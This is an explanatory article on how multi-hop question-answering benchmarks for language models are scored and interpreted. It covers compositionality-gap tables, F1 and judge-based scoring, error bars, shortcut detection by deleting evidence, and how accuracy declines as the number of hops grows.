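The compositionality gap leaves out cases where a model answers the whole question correctly but gets a step wrong. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...*, tested whether systems that answer a whole question can also answer its separate steps. In one example from HotpotQA, a system was asked in which year Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. It correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film it was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. The system may have just matched the band's name to the nearest year.

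A two-by-two table sets the steps against the whole. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, supply figures for one. They took two-hop questions for which Tang and colleagues had written out the steps, and dropped any that the models they tested could answer without both documents. They then translated the questions and documents from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so that the two documents could be in different languages. These are the results for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, with everything in English:

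| | Whole right | Whole wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 88% | 14% |
| At least one step wrong | 12% | 86% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

Meng and colleagues calculate percentages separately for correct and wrong answers to the full question, rather than for all questions together, so each column adds up to 100 percent. They say in their summary that the model missed the first step but got the full question right in up to 33 percent of multilingual cases, and got both steps right but the full question wrong in up to 18 percent of cases. The 33 percent is a share of correct answers to Chinese questions with at least one document in another language. The 18 percent is a share of wrong answers in tests entirely in Chinese. For English questions, mixing the languages raised the share of correct answers with a wrong step from 12 to 16 percent and lowered the share of wrong answers with both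 steps right from 14 to 11 percent.

The compositionality gap is a share of the top row, so the 14 percent does not measure it. To calculate the gap, we also need to know how many of the multi-hop questions the model answered correctly. If it answered 30 percent correctly, the gap would be 27 percent, and if it answered 70 percent correctly, the gap would be 6 percent.

Tang and colleagues give all the combinations as shares of the same 1,000 questions, so their figures fill the table completely. For DecompRC, a system that splits questions into steps, they are:

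| | Whole right | Whole wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 31.3% | 3.0% | 34.3% |
| At least one step wrong | 31.8% | 33.9% | 65.7% |
| Total | 63.1% | 36.9% | 100% |

The system answered both steps correctly but got the full question wrong on 3.0 percent of all questions. These cases make up 8.7 percent of the questions with both steps right, which is the compositionality gap, and 8.1 percent of the full questions it got wrong, which is the measure Meng and colleagues use. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) also divides by the number of wrong answers, but it counts the wrong answers for which the system had retrieved the evidence for every hop, whether or not it could answer the steps. Its average of 58.6 percent therefore can't be compared with either figure.

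When DecompRC answered a whole question correctly, it got a step wrong half the time. Some of these answers came from shortcuts, but a model that gets a step wrong may still have used the first document. Meng and colleagues estimated how much each document contributed to Gemma's answers, and the first document accounted for at least a third of the total even when Gemma got the first step wrong.

Questions where the model gets both steps right but the whole wrong are also hard to interpret. When Meng and colleagues gave the model the steps and its own answers to them, its average F1 on these questions rose from 7 to 40. The second step has the same correct answer as the whole question, so the model should only have needed to repeat its second answer. A score of 40 suggests that part of the problem was the form of the answers. Some of the model's errors on Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions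 were answers in the wrong language.

### What counts as a right answer

All of these measures depend on a rule for deciding when an answer is right. Exact match requires the same words as the gold answer, usually after removing capitals, punctuation and articles. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the gold answer, with recall, the share of the gold answer's words that the model gave:

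F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the gold answer is "Lethe Harbour" and the model writes "Orsk was born in Lethe Harbour". This answer scores zero on exact match. Its precision is 2/6 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.5. The wrong answer "Sable Harbour" also has an F1 of 0.5, because one of its two words matches the gold answer.

Both rules penalize a model for extra words. Models may write more when a question has more hops, which lowers their scores even if their reasoning is no worse. If a model always finds the right answer but puts it in a full sentence on 5 percent of one-hop questions and 20 percent of four-hop questions, its exact-match score will be 15 points lower on the four-hop questions. Gu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before answering. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 55 to 73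 percent, but when it had to write out the answers to the same questions, exact match fell from 21 to 15 percent, because its responses averaged 1,812 tokens and often surrounded the answer with other text.

The gold answers may also get longer, since a question that draws on four paragraphs can need a fuller answer than a question about one. Longer answers are harder to match exactly, but F1 gives partial credit. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the gold answer is "Erick Sermon, Redman and Keith Murray" and the model answers only "Erick Sermon", which scores zero on exact match and 0.5 on F1.

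Many researchers now have another language model judge whether an answer means the same as the gold answer. *NovelHopQA* used GPT-4.1. These model judges agree with people better than word matching does. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), the weakest of three judges had a correlation of 0.65 with human decisions, while F1 reached at most 0.45, with the most favourable cut-off for counting an answer as right.

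But answer length can also bias a judge. A lenient judge may accept a long answer because it mentions both Orsk and Quill, and a strict judge may reject a right answer over a mistake in the surrounding text. Either tendency would have more effect at higher hop counts if answers there are longer. One remedy is to have people check a sample of the judge's decisions at each hop count, because an overall average can hide a drop. A judge that agreed with people on 97 percent of two-hop questions and 87 percent of four-hop questions would still average 92 percent.

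The scoring rule can change a result by more than the differences researchers want to explain. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) measures how often retrieved passages contain the fact needed for a given hop. On MuSiQue, the figure was 59.8 percent when measured by searching for the answer's words but 49.1 percent when measured by a judge, because a passage can contain the right name without stating the right fact about it. For DecompRC, the share of correctly answered multi-hop questions that had a wrong step drops from 50 to 38 percent if near matches to the gold answer also count as correct.

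### How much is noise

The questions in a test are a sample of all those its makers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

and for the difference between two scores on separate sets of questions it is

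SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

With 1,000 questions at each hop count and accuracy around 80 percent, each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. The true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one about 95 percent of the time, so a drop between hop counts has to be larger than 3.5 points to be distinguished from noise.

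Gupta and colleagues have about 1,000 questions at each chain length, and the questions differ from one length to the next. With excerpts of 64,000 tokens, OpenAI's o1 scored 92.5, 87.7, 85.0 and 82.2 percent on questions of one to four hops. Treating each score as a share of 1,000 independent questions gives these margins:

| Comparison | Drop in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One hop to two | 4.9 | ±2.6 |
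| Two hops to three | 2.7 | ±3.0 |
| Three hops to four | 2.8 | ±3.2 |
| One hop to four | 10.4 | ±2.9 |

Accuracy clearly declines overall, but the last two steps of the decline could be noise. It isn't strong confirmation that all seven models Gupta and colleagues tested did worse with four hops than with three, because they all answered the same questions. If the four-hop set happened to contain more hard questions than usual, all seven scores would have dropped together. A tester would need about 2,500 questions at each hop count to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 3-point drop.

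Most tests have fewer questions for longer chains, so scores on those chains are less certain. In MuSiQue's validation set, a score of 70 percent has a standard error of 1.3 points on two-hop questions, 1.7 on three-hop and 2.3 on four-hop. After filtering, Meng and colleagues had 803 two-hop, 327 three-hop and 182 four-hop questions, and Gemma's F1 on the English versions was 56.1, 48.8 and 40.5. The 15.6-point drop from two hops to four is well above its margin of error of about 8 points. The 8.3-point drop from three hops to four is within its margin of about 9, though the true margin is probably a little smaller because, as Miller notes, the formula for a proportion slightly overstates the error for F1.

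Comparing steps within the same chains is more precise, because a hard document tends to lower the score at both steps. Miller gives a formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it works equally well for two steps of the same chains:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

If the o1 scores of 85.0 and 82.2 had come from the third and fourth steps of the same 1,000 chains, with a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference would shrink from 3.2 to 2.3 points, and the 2.8-point drop would exceed it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of comparison from two models to several.

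Asking many questions about the same text reduces precision. If a model misunderstands one novel, it may get many of the questions about that novel wrong, so 1,000 questions on 83 novels carry less information than 1,000 questions on 1,000 novels. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between scores on the same text. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. If it also tripled the margins for o1, the 10.4-point drop from one hop to four would still be too large to attribute to noise, but the 4.9-point drop from one hop to two would not. Errors of this size seem to be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small.

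### What a hop-indexed table should state

Testers who publish a table of accuracy by hop should name the measure and, if they asked the steps separately, say whose earlier answers the model received. They should give the number of questions or chains behind each figure, the number of documents these come from, and standard errors that allow for questions sharing a document. They should also say whether the figures for different hops come from the same chains, because that determines how large a drop has to be to be meaningful. If they report a compositionality gap, they should include the counts from all four cells of the two-by-two table so that readers can calculate the other ratios.

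The table should also include the scoring rule and any filtering. For each hop count, it should give the score that guessing would earn and, if a model judged the answers, how often people agreed with it. Gupta and colleagues gave their seven models only the paragraphs each question needed, then removed every question that any model missed. The models missed slightly more of the four-hop questions than of the one-hop ones, so the filter probably made the decline in accuracy look a little smaller.

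For the worked example, a sufficient note might read: "We measured gold-prefix accuracy at each step of the same 1,000 four-hop chains, from 83 novels. Each step has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. We removed no questions and clustered standard errors by novel."

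## Does a correct answer show that the model used every hop?

A correct answer does not show that the model used every hop. A model can correctly answer 1871 to the bridge question without going from the Corran Bridge to Tarn, Orsk and Lethe Harbour. Researchers call it a shortcut when a model reaches the right answer but skips one or more intended hops. This is the reverse of the compositionality gap, where a model gets every step right but the whole question wrong. The most direct way to look for shortcuts is to delete one of the needed facts and ask the question again.

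### Three ways around the chain

The bridge passage can illustrate all three of the bypasses that Tao and colleagues list: recall, an unmarked shorter path and surface cues.

A model may have learned the answer, or part of it, in training. The Corran Bridge is invented, so no model can have learned about it. But if Tarn and Orsk were real, the training data might have included the fact that one taught the other, and the model wouldn't need that sentence in the document. Asking the nested question without the document shows whether a model can recall the final answer, but not whether it recalls one hop and takes the rest from the document. Memory can also override the text. In an example from *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (2025), the model has to answer as if Paris were in Italy. The Eiffel Tower would then be in Italy too, but a model that relies on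 stored facts answers France.

The document may also contain a shorter path that nobody marked. Suppose the passage included the sentence "The designer of the Corran Bridge learned her trade from a man born in Lethe Harbour." A model could go straight from the bridge to the town without identifying Tarn or Orsk, even though the official list of evidence would still have four sentences. Books are likely to contain many such paths because they tend to repeat their main facts.

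Surface cues are harder to notice, and the original passage has one. Deleting "Tarn trained under Pavel Orsk" removes the only link between Tarn and Orsk, but a model can still reach 1871 by elimination, because Holt trained under Quill and that leaves Orsk as the only teacher without a pupil. Elimination also works if we delete the sentence about who designed the Corran Bridge, or the one about where Orsk was born. Only deleting the sentence that contains 1871 prevents a model from working out the answer.

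### When one hop is enough

Another HotpotQA question has the same fault as the one about Kurt Vonnegut. It asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs supplied describes an animal (the bonobo, once called the pygmy chimpanzee), so the reader can go straight to that paragraph without finding out which animal the reserve protects.

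Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) used this example in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* and measured how common the problem was. They trained a model based on Google's BERT to read each of the ten paragraphs separately, and took its answer from the paragraph that looked most likely to contain one. This model could not combine paragraphs, but it scored 67 F1 on HotpotQA, when the best published system scored about 70. It still scored 52 when they cut each question to five words, starting from the question word.

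People could skip hops too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions without the paragraph needed for the first hop, and the students scored 82 F1. Other students, who had all ten paragraphs, scored 87.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, and only 27 needed both hops. Another 35 had weak distractors, as the bonobo question does. In 26 more, part of the question was redundant. For example, one question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures adds that he was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, which isn't needed to identify him because the company had only one founder. For eight questions, a single sentence contained all the necessary information, and the remaining four had wrong or ambiguous official answers.

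A drop in accuracy after a tester adds stronger distractors doesn't show that the questions now require every hop. Min and colleagues replaced the original distractors with paragraphs more likely to mislead their single-paragraph model, and its score fell from 67 to 47. When they retrained it with distractors of the same kind, its score rose to 60, although it still read only one paragraph at a time.

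### Answers put together from separate pieces

A model that can combine paragraphs might do so even when one hop would be enough. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure how much models actually relied on shortcuts. "DiRe" stands for disconnected reasoning, in which a model finds each fact without using another to select it.

One example is a question about which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. A model is meant to find the year, 1947, and use it to pick out India. But if the text mentions only one country gaining independence, the model could pick out India without finding the year.

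To test for this, they delete the fact about the Cold War and record the model's answer and how confident it is. They then restore that fact, delete the one about India, and record both again. If the more confident of the two answers is correct, the model didn't need to see both facts together. With k facts there are 2^(k−1) − 1 ways to divide them into two groups, so three for a three-hop question and seven for a four-hop question. They count the model's reasoning as disconnected if any of these divisions produces the right answer.

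XLNet, a large model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but disconnected reasoning could explain all but 17.5 of those points. A much simpler system had about as many unexplained points, so most of XLNet's advantage over it came from disconnected reasoning. A version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time served as a check. As expected, it scored almost the same on the divided evidence as on the full text.

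Asking a model to identify its evidence doesn't solve the problem. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the divided versions, it picked out the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 without seeing all the facts together. They had more success asking models to judge whether the text was sufficient to answer the question, which is the idea behind MuSiQue's unanswerable twins. This reduced the score XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. But Xiao (2026) warns in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that when testers remove evidence, the remaining words or their position can reveal which version is incomplete.

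The DiRe test also penalizes a model that already knows one of the facts, even if it connects that fact correctly with the others. A model may also behave differently with part of the text than with all of it, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge, and this is a problem for any test that deletes text.

### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

In September 2026, Tao and colleagues applied a simpler deletion test to current models. They give the model the full text and keep the questions it answers correctly. For each of these, they remove the evidence for one hop, ask the same question, put the evidence back, and go on to the next hop. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) is the average share of these deletions that make the answer wrong:

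BNR = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (wᵢ ÷ hᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions the model answers correctly with the full text. For question i, the tester deletes hᵢ pieces of evidence, one at a time, and the model answers wrongly after wᵢ of those deletions.

If a model answers the bridge question by elimination, one of the four deletions makes its answer wrong, so the question scores 25 percent. If a second question has two hops and both deletions make the answer wrong, it scores 100 percent. The BNR for the pair is the average of the two scores, 62.5 percent. Pooling the six deletions would give 50 percent. Scoring each question separately before averaging keeps longer chains from counting for more.

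A model might also fail because deleting any text disrupts it, or because its answers vary from one run to the next. As a matched control, Tao and colleagues therefore deleted about the same amount of text from elsewhere in the document. The averages below are for three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) on five sets of questions.

| Question set | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, other text missing | Accuracy, one piece of evidence missing |
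|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are standard question sets based on Wikipedia. On these sets, deleting a piece of evidence left a correct answer correct in 73 to 83 percent of cases. Deleting other text made almost no difference, so the missing evidence caused the drop in accuracy.

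The figure for MuSiQue is lower than shortcuts in the text can easily explain. A model that always skipped to the last hop would fail only when the paragraph containing the answer was missing, which is one deletion in two for a two-hop question, one in three for three hops and one in four for four hops. Tao and colleagues used 430, 244 and 116 questions of these lengths, so that model's BNR would be about 41 percent. The actual BNR was 27.4 percent, which means the models often gave the right answer when the paragraph containing it was gone. Another paragraph may sometimes have repeated the answer, but memory is the more likely source, since the facts come from Wikipedia and models are trained on Wikipedia.

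HotpotQA's BNR is also well below the 50 percent that a last-hop reader would get on two-hop questions. But some HotpotQA questions ask for a comparison, and a model missing half the evidence can still guess between the two names and be right half the time. Tao and colleagues also deleted only the supporting sentences from HotpotQA, so the rest of the paragraph may have revealed the answer.

FalseCoTQA takes MuSiQue questions and adds false chains that lead to wrong answers. Plausible Distractors does the same with HotpotQA questions. Tao and colleagues left the false chains in place during every deletion. BNR was higher on both sets, but about half of the deletions still did no harm. Accuracy with the full text was 24 points lower on FalseCoTQA than on Plausible Distractors, but BNR was also lower on FalseCoTQA, so more of the hops don't necessarily matter in a harder test.

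### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions to remove these bypasses. To prevent recall, they replaced the people, places and works along each chain with invented ones. In their example, a question about a manuscript by Alan Reed's son becomes a question about a manuscript by Evan Hale's son, and the manuscript and the museum that displays it also get new names. The original paragraphs stay in the text as background.

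They also split some relations into two statements that the model has to combine. The text gives the manuscript's entry number in an exhibition catalogue and states elsewhere which museum that entry names, instead of stating directly that the museum displays the manuscript. At least half of the hops in each question, including the last, were meant to be split this way, but the automatic checks didn't reject a question when the two halves weren't properly separated.

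Finally, they added a complete competing path for every hop. Hale's son wrote one manuscript, and Hale's nephew wrote another, which is on display at a different museum. A model that looks for any relative of Hale who wrote a manuscript now finds two candidates, and only the word "son" in the question distinguishes them. Adding "Tarn shared a studio with Josef Quill" to the bridge passage could have a similar effect. Sharing a studio with someone isn't training under them, so the answer would still be 1871. But if the sentence about Orsk were missing, a model would have a reason to follow Quill to Sable Point and answer 1894.

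Tao and colleagues found that the average BNR rose from 27.4 to 94.4 percent. They fixed the final set of questions before running any deletions, so they couldn't have produced this increase by selecting questions that gave the desired result. Accuracy with the full text fell from 86–89 percent to 68.5–83.5 percent, so BNR covers a different group of questions in each version. But among questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, the increase was still 67 to 70 points.

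When the models had the full text and answered a rebuilt question incorrectly, 64 to 70 percent of their wrong answers were exactly the endpoint of one of the competing paths. This means the models had usually followed a chain but made a wrong step along it.

Deleting any text can make a correct answer wrong, which accounts for part of the 94.4 percent. Deleting irrelevant text made 2 to 3 percent of correct answers wrong on the original questions and 7 to 10 percent on the rebuilt ones. Deleting the evidence had a much larger effect, with only about 6 percent of correct answers remaining correct.

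To find out which changes mattered, they added the competing paths separately on a sample of 73 questions. "Strict" paths differ from what the question asks only at the hop under test. "Flexible" paths can differ at a later hop instead, and some are incomplete.

| Version of the questions | Accuracy, three current models | BNR, three current models | Accuracy, six earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
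| Original | 94.9% | 23.3% | 65.5% |
| New names and split relations only | 93.0% | 57.9% | 58.8% |
| With flexible paths | 89.8% | 85.2% | 34.2% |
| With strict paths | 87.9% | 86.8% | 25.3% |
| With both | 82.8% | 91.3% | 19.5% |

New names and split relations more than doubled BNR, to 57.9 percent, while barely affecting accuracy, which is consistent with recall having been a major way to bypass the hops. But most of that BNR could come from the last hop alone. Once the answer is an invented name, deleting the last piece of evidence should nearly always make the model fail, which by itself would give this sample a BNR of about 41 percent. On that assumption, deleting the evidence for an earlier hop made the answer wrong less than a third of the time. With no rival answer in the text, a model could pick the only plausible name left, as it can in the bridge passage. With both kinds of competing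 path in the text, the same calculation suggests that deleting the evidence for an earlier hop made the answer wrong about 85 percent of the time.

The competing paths also account for most of the fall in accuracy among the six earlier models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Tao and colleagues didn't measure these models' BNR, so the fall doesn't show that the models relied more on shortcuts. The models may instead have been worse at choosing between similar paths.

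### Sixteen models on long documents

Tao and colleagues started from LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions on long texts, but used its questions only as a guide to style. They invented new chains and scattered the evidence and the competing paths through the documents. This produced 216 questions with prompts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. The open-ended scores below are averages of three runs, and each multiple-choice score comes from one run.

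| Model | Original questions, multiple choice | New questions, multiple choice | New questions, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4% | 94.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 75.5% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 64.8% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8% | 79.6% | 52.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 42.4% |
| Hy4 Preview | 64.4% | 52.8% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
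| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 56.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 63.9% | 60.2% | 36.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 64.8% | 53.2% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.0% | 55.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2% | 38.9% | 29.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 61.6% | 50.9% | 27.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.7% | 48.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 62.5% | 35.2% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.3% | 49.5% | 26.1% |

The models score similarly on the original questions, within 13.9 points of each other. With 216 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so many of the differences could be noise. On the new questions in the same multiple-choice format, scores range over 59.2 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on the original questions but second lowest on these.

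The two columns are for different questions, so the wider range doesn't show that the original scores came from shortcuts. The new questions require carefully tracking invented names through long texts, and models may differ more in that skill than in the skills needed for the original questions. Tao and colleagues measured BNR on the new questions only for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, and it was 96.5 to 98.1 percent. These models answered between 58 and 89 of the 216 questions correctly with the full text. Claude Opus 5 answered far more of them, but nobody has reported its BNR.

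A cruder deletion test suggests that the original LongBench v2 questions seldom depend on a single passage. Tao and colleagues removed a random fifth of each document, three times. If a question depended on a single passage, a correct answer would stay correct after all three deletions about half the time (0.8³ = 51 percent). In a sample of 100 LongBench v2 questions, 75 to 82 percent of correct answers stayed correct, though some of these were probably lucky guesses among the four options. Accuracy on Loong, a set of questions over several long documents, fell by 17 to 22 points under the same treatment, so long texts don't always contain this much redundant evidence.

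### What a deletion can't show

Tao and colleagues state that BNR measures whether a correct answer survives a deletion, "not whether the model internally used that hop". A model can use a hop when it is present and still answer correctly without it, and it can also answer incorrectly after the deletion of a hop it had not used.

A model may use a hop when it is available and reach the answer another way when it isn't. For example, a model could follow all four hops to 1871 when given the full bridge passage, but reach the same answer by elimination when the sentence about Orsk is missing. Its BNR on the question would be 25 percent, the same as for a model that used elimination both times.

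Repeated facts cause a similar problem. If a document states twice that Orsk was born in Lethe Harbour, deleting either sentence doesn't change the answer, even though the model needs one of them. Such repetition may partly explain the low BNR that Tao and colleagues found on FRAMES, a set of questions with links to the Wikipedia articles that answer them. They had a model work out the hops and quote the evidence for each, then deleted the quoted text from the articles. On 81 questions, the three models scored about 98 percent with the full text, and their BNR was 6.6 to 8.1 percent. They also removed passages where the same names appeared together, but they note that this may have left other ways to reach the answer. In a book, a tester would have to find every statement of a fact, including paraphrases, before concluding that a model didn't need it.

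Conversely, a deletion can make an answer wrong even though the model never used the hop in the intended way. On the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, each deletion removes a whole paragraph, including any other useful text in it. The model may also decline to answer because text is missing, which counts as a failure even if it could have reached the answer by another route.

How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on its instructions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested two models on questions that the supplied material covered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90 percent. With one added sentence telling them to stay within the material, these figures fell to 0 and 6 percent. But Xiao tested 12 models that were told to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, and they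 still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of such questions.

In their MuSiQue prompt, Tao and colleagues instruct the model to answer from the passages and output only the answer, with no option to reply that the text is insufficient. A stricter prompt would probably have raised the BNR of the original questions without changing how the models answer when they have the full text, so BNR figures are comparable only when the prompts are the same. The figures also depend on how much text each deletion removes and on who judges the answers. Most published figures come from one run with the full text and one run for each deletion.

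BNR is still useful for judging a set of questions. If a model can usually answer correctly without the evidence for a hop, a correct answer does little to show that it took that hop. If BNR is high, a correct answer shows that the model depended on the evidence for nearly every hop, though not that it used the pieces in order or formed the intermediate answers.

### Filling a gap from memory

When a model still answers correctly after a deletion, BNR doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or found it by a second path in the text. *FondueQA* (Frey, 2026) separates these cases by placing each needed fact in exactly one document. If a model still answers correctly after that document is removed, it can't have found the fact elsewhere in the text, so it must have relied on memory or guessed. The questions were also new when they were published in November 2026, so models couldn't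 have memorized them from an earlier release, as they might have with older sets.

Models filled the gaps better when the facts concerned well-known people and things. Their success also depended on which document was missing. A bridging document, which leads to the intermediate answer, could help a model more than the document that contained the final answer.

A plausible explanation for this is that the model may already know the final fact. Suppose a question asks for the birth year of the architect of an obscure chapel, and the architect is Christopher Wren. If Wren's biography is missing, the document on the chapel still supplies his name, and the model can remember that he was born in 1632. If the document on the chapel is missing, the model has a biography with the right year but no reason to connect it with the chapel. The result would presumably be different if the chapel were famous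 and its architect obscure. An average over all deletions, such as BNR, hides such differences, so testers should also report results by hop position.

Knowing a missing fact doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Frey found that models could sometimes recall a fact when asked for it alone, but failed to use it when given only some of the documents. This was especially common when the remaining text mentioned other plausible candidates, which lowered exact match by up to 15 points. *ImplicitHop* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model learns who has become president and already knows that person's spouse, but can't name the president's spouse. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tend to suppress what they know whenever they are given a text, even when the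 text is irrelevant or supplies only the other half of the answer.

That tendency makes the higher BNR on FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors harder to interpret. Adding a false chain may have made the models depend more on the real evidence, or it may only have kept them from giving an answer they could otherwise have recalled. Tao and colleagues' rebuilt questions largely avoid this ambiguity because they use invented names, which no model can recall from training. For questions about real people and places, the tester would need to ask for each deleted fact separately, without the document, to check whether the model can recall it.

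## How much does accuracy fall as the chain gets longer?

Accuracy usually falls as the number of hops rises, but by very different amounts in different tests. Each added hop lowers accuracy by about a third of a percentage point in one of the conditions described below, and by 25 points in another. Testers rarely manage to change only the number of hops. Questions with more hops often have longer answers, more evidence to find or more distractors, and any of these could lower accuracy even if the reasoning were no harder.

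### How NovelHopQA adds hops

NovelHopQA varies the number of hops and the length of the text separately, and each question draws on a single book. Gupta and colleagues picked 100 novels from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books, and kept the 83 that were at least 128,000 tokens long. For each novel, GPT-4o-mini proposed five keywords central to the plot, such as characters or places, and the team kept only those that appeared at least 50 times.

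A program then chose a paragraph containing one of the keywords, and GPT-4o wrote a one-hop question about it. To add a hop, a model picked a related keyword from that paragraph, and the program looked for another paragraph containing both keywords. GPT-4o then wrote a new question that was meant to require both paragraphs. Repeating this gave questions on three and four paragraphs, with 1,000 questions at each hop count. The model under test receives a continuous excerpt of 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens that contains all the paragraphs needed to answer the question.

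This method links paragraphs by shared words, but it doesn't ensure that one step supplies the name the next step needs, as the name-hiding check in MuSiQue does. In the worked example from Gupta and colleagues, a woman finds a map in an attic, matches the X on it to a carving on a statue, takes a key from a compartment in the statue, and uses it to open a pedestal under an oak tree. The four-hop question is how she opened the pedestal using the map, the statue clues and the key. The question contains all the intermediate answers, and a reader can learn from the last paragraph alone that the key opens the pedestal.

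Ten undergraduates each judged 260 of the questions. They gave the match between questions and paragraphs about 6.6 out of 7, and they thought about 95 percent of questions needed exactly the intended number of steps, whatever the hop count. But the number of steps a question needs is hard to judge by reading. The judges' sample form includes a three-hop question about *Moby-Dick* that asks why Starbuck, and not Queequeg, secured Captain Ahab's rope. Of the three excerpts on the form, only the third mentions the rope, and it says Starbuck secured it. Gupta and colleagues don't report deleting the needed paragraphs one at a time, so nobody knows how many of the hops are necessary.

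Memory seems to contribute little to the scores. When given no text, the models correctly answered 4 to 7 percent of the one-hop questions and 1 or 2 percent of the four-hop ones, in samples of 100 questions at each hop count. Excluding questions that models can answer without the text would reduce the fall in accuracy by only about half a point.

### Finding the evidence and combining it

The figures below are average percentages for seven models, all of which wrote out their reasoning before answering.

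| Text the model received | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Fall, one to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed paragraphs only | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 1.0 |
| 64,000-token excerpt | 86.4 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 73.8 | 12.6 |
| 96,000-token excerpt | 83.5 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 71.9 | 11.6 |
| 128,000-token excerpt | 81.7 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 68.9 | 12.8 |
| Seven retrieved passages | 54.7 | 49.8 | 47.2 | 43.8 | 10.9 |

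With 64,000 tokens of text, all seven models were less accurate on four-hop questions than on one-hop questions. The drop ranged from 7.5 points for GPT-4o-mini to 17.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and more than half of the fall came with the second hop.

When the models received only the paragraphs they needed, their accuracy fell by just 1.0 point, a difference that sampling error could produce in any one model. They handled four paragraphs, about 900 tokens in total, almost as well as one. Extra hops lowered accuracy more when the same paragraphs were scattered through a long excerpt, which suggests that the models had more trouble finding the evidence than combining it.

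The last row of the table supports this. In that condition, a search program split the novel into 350-token passages and gave the model the seven most similar to the question. The text was short, but some of the evidence could be missing, and accuracy again fell by about 11 points from one-hop to four-hop questions.

The effect of excerpt length is harder to explain. Doubling the excerpt from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 6.0 points at every hop count. Four-hop questions lost only 4.9 points, compared with 4.6 for one-hop questions, though they should have lost the most if a longer text made each paragraph separately harder to find.

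The first row is also a flawed measure of whether models combine facts. Without the sentences about Maren Holt, a model can answer the bridge question by picking the only year in the passage. Restoring those sentences would lower that model's score as if the evidence had become harder to find, even though the model had never combined the facts. The comparison shows that the surrounding text causes most of the fall in accuracy, but not that the models are good at following chains.

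### Less than the product rule predicts

Accuracy at four hops in the 64,000-token excerpts averaged 73.8 percent. The product rule would predict 56 percent (0.864^4) if every hop were as hard as a one-hop question and mistakes were independent. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 percent, compared with the rule's prediction of 32 percent.

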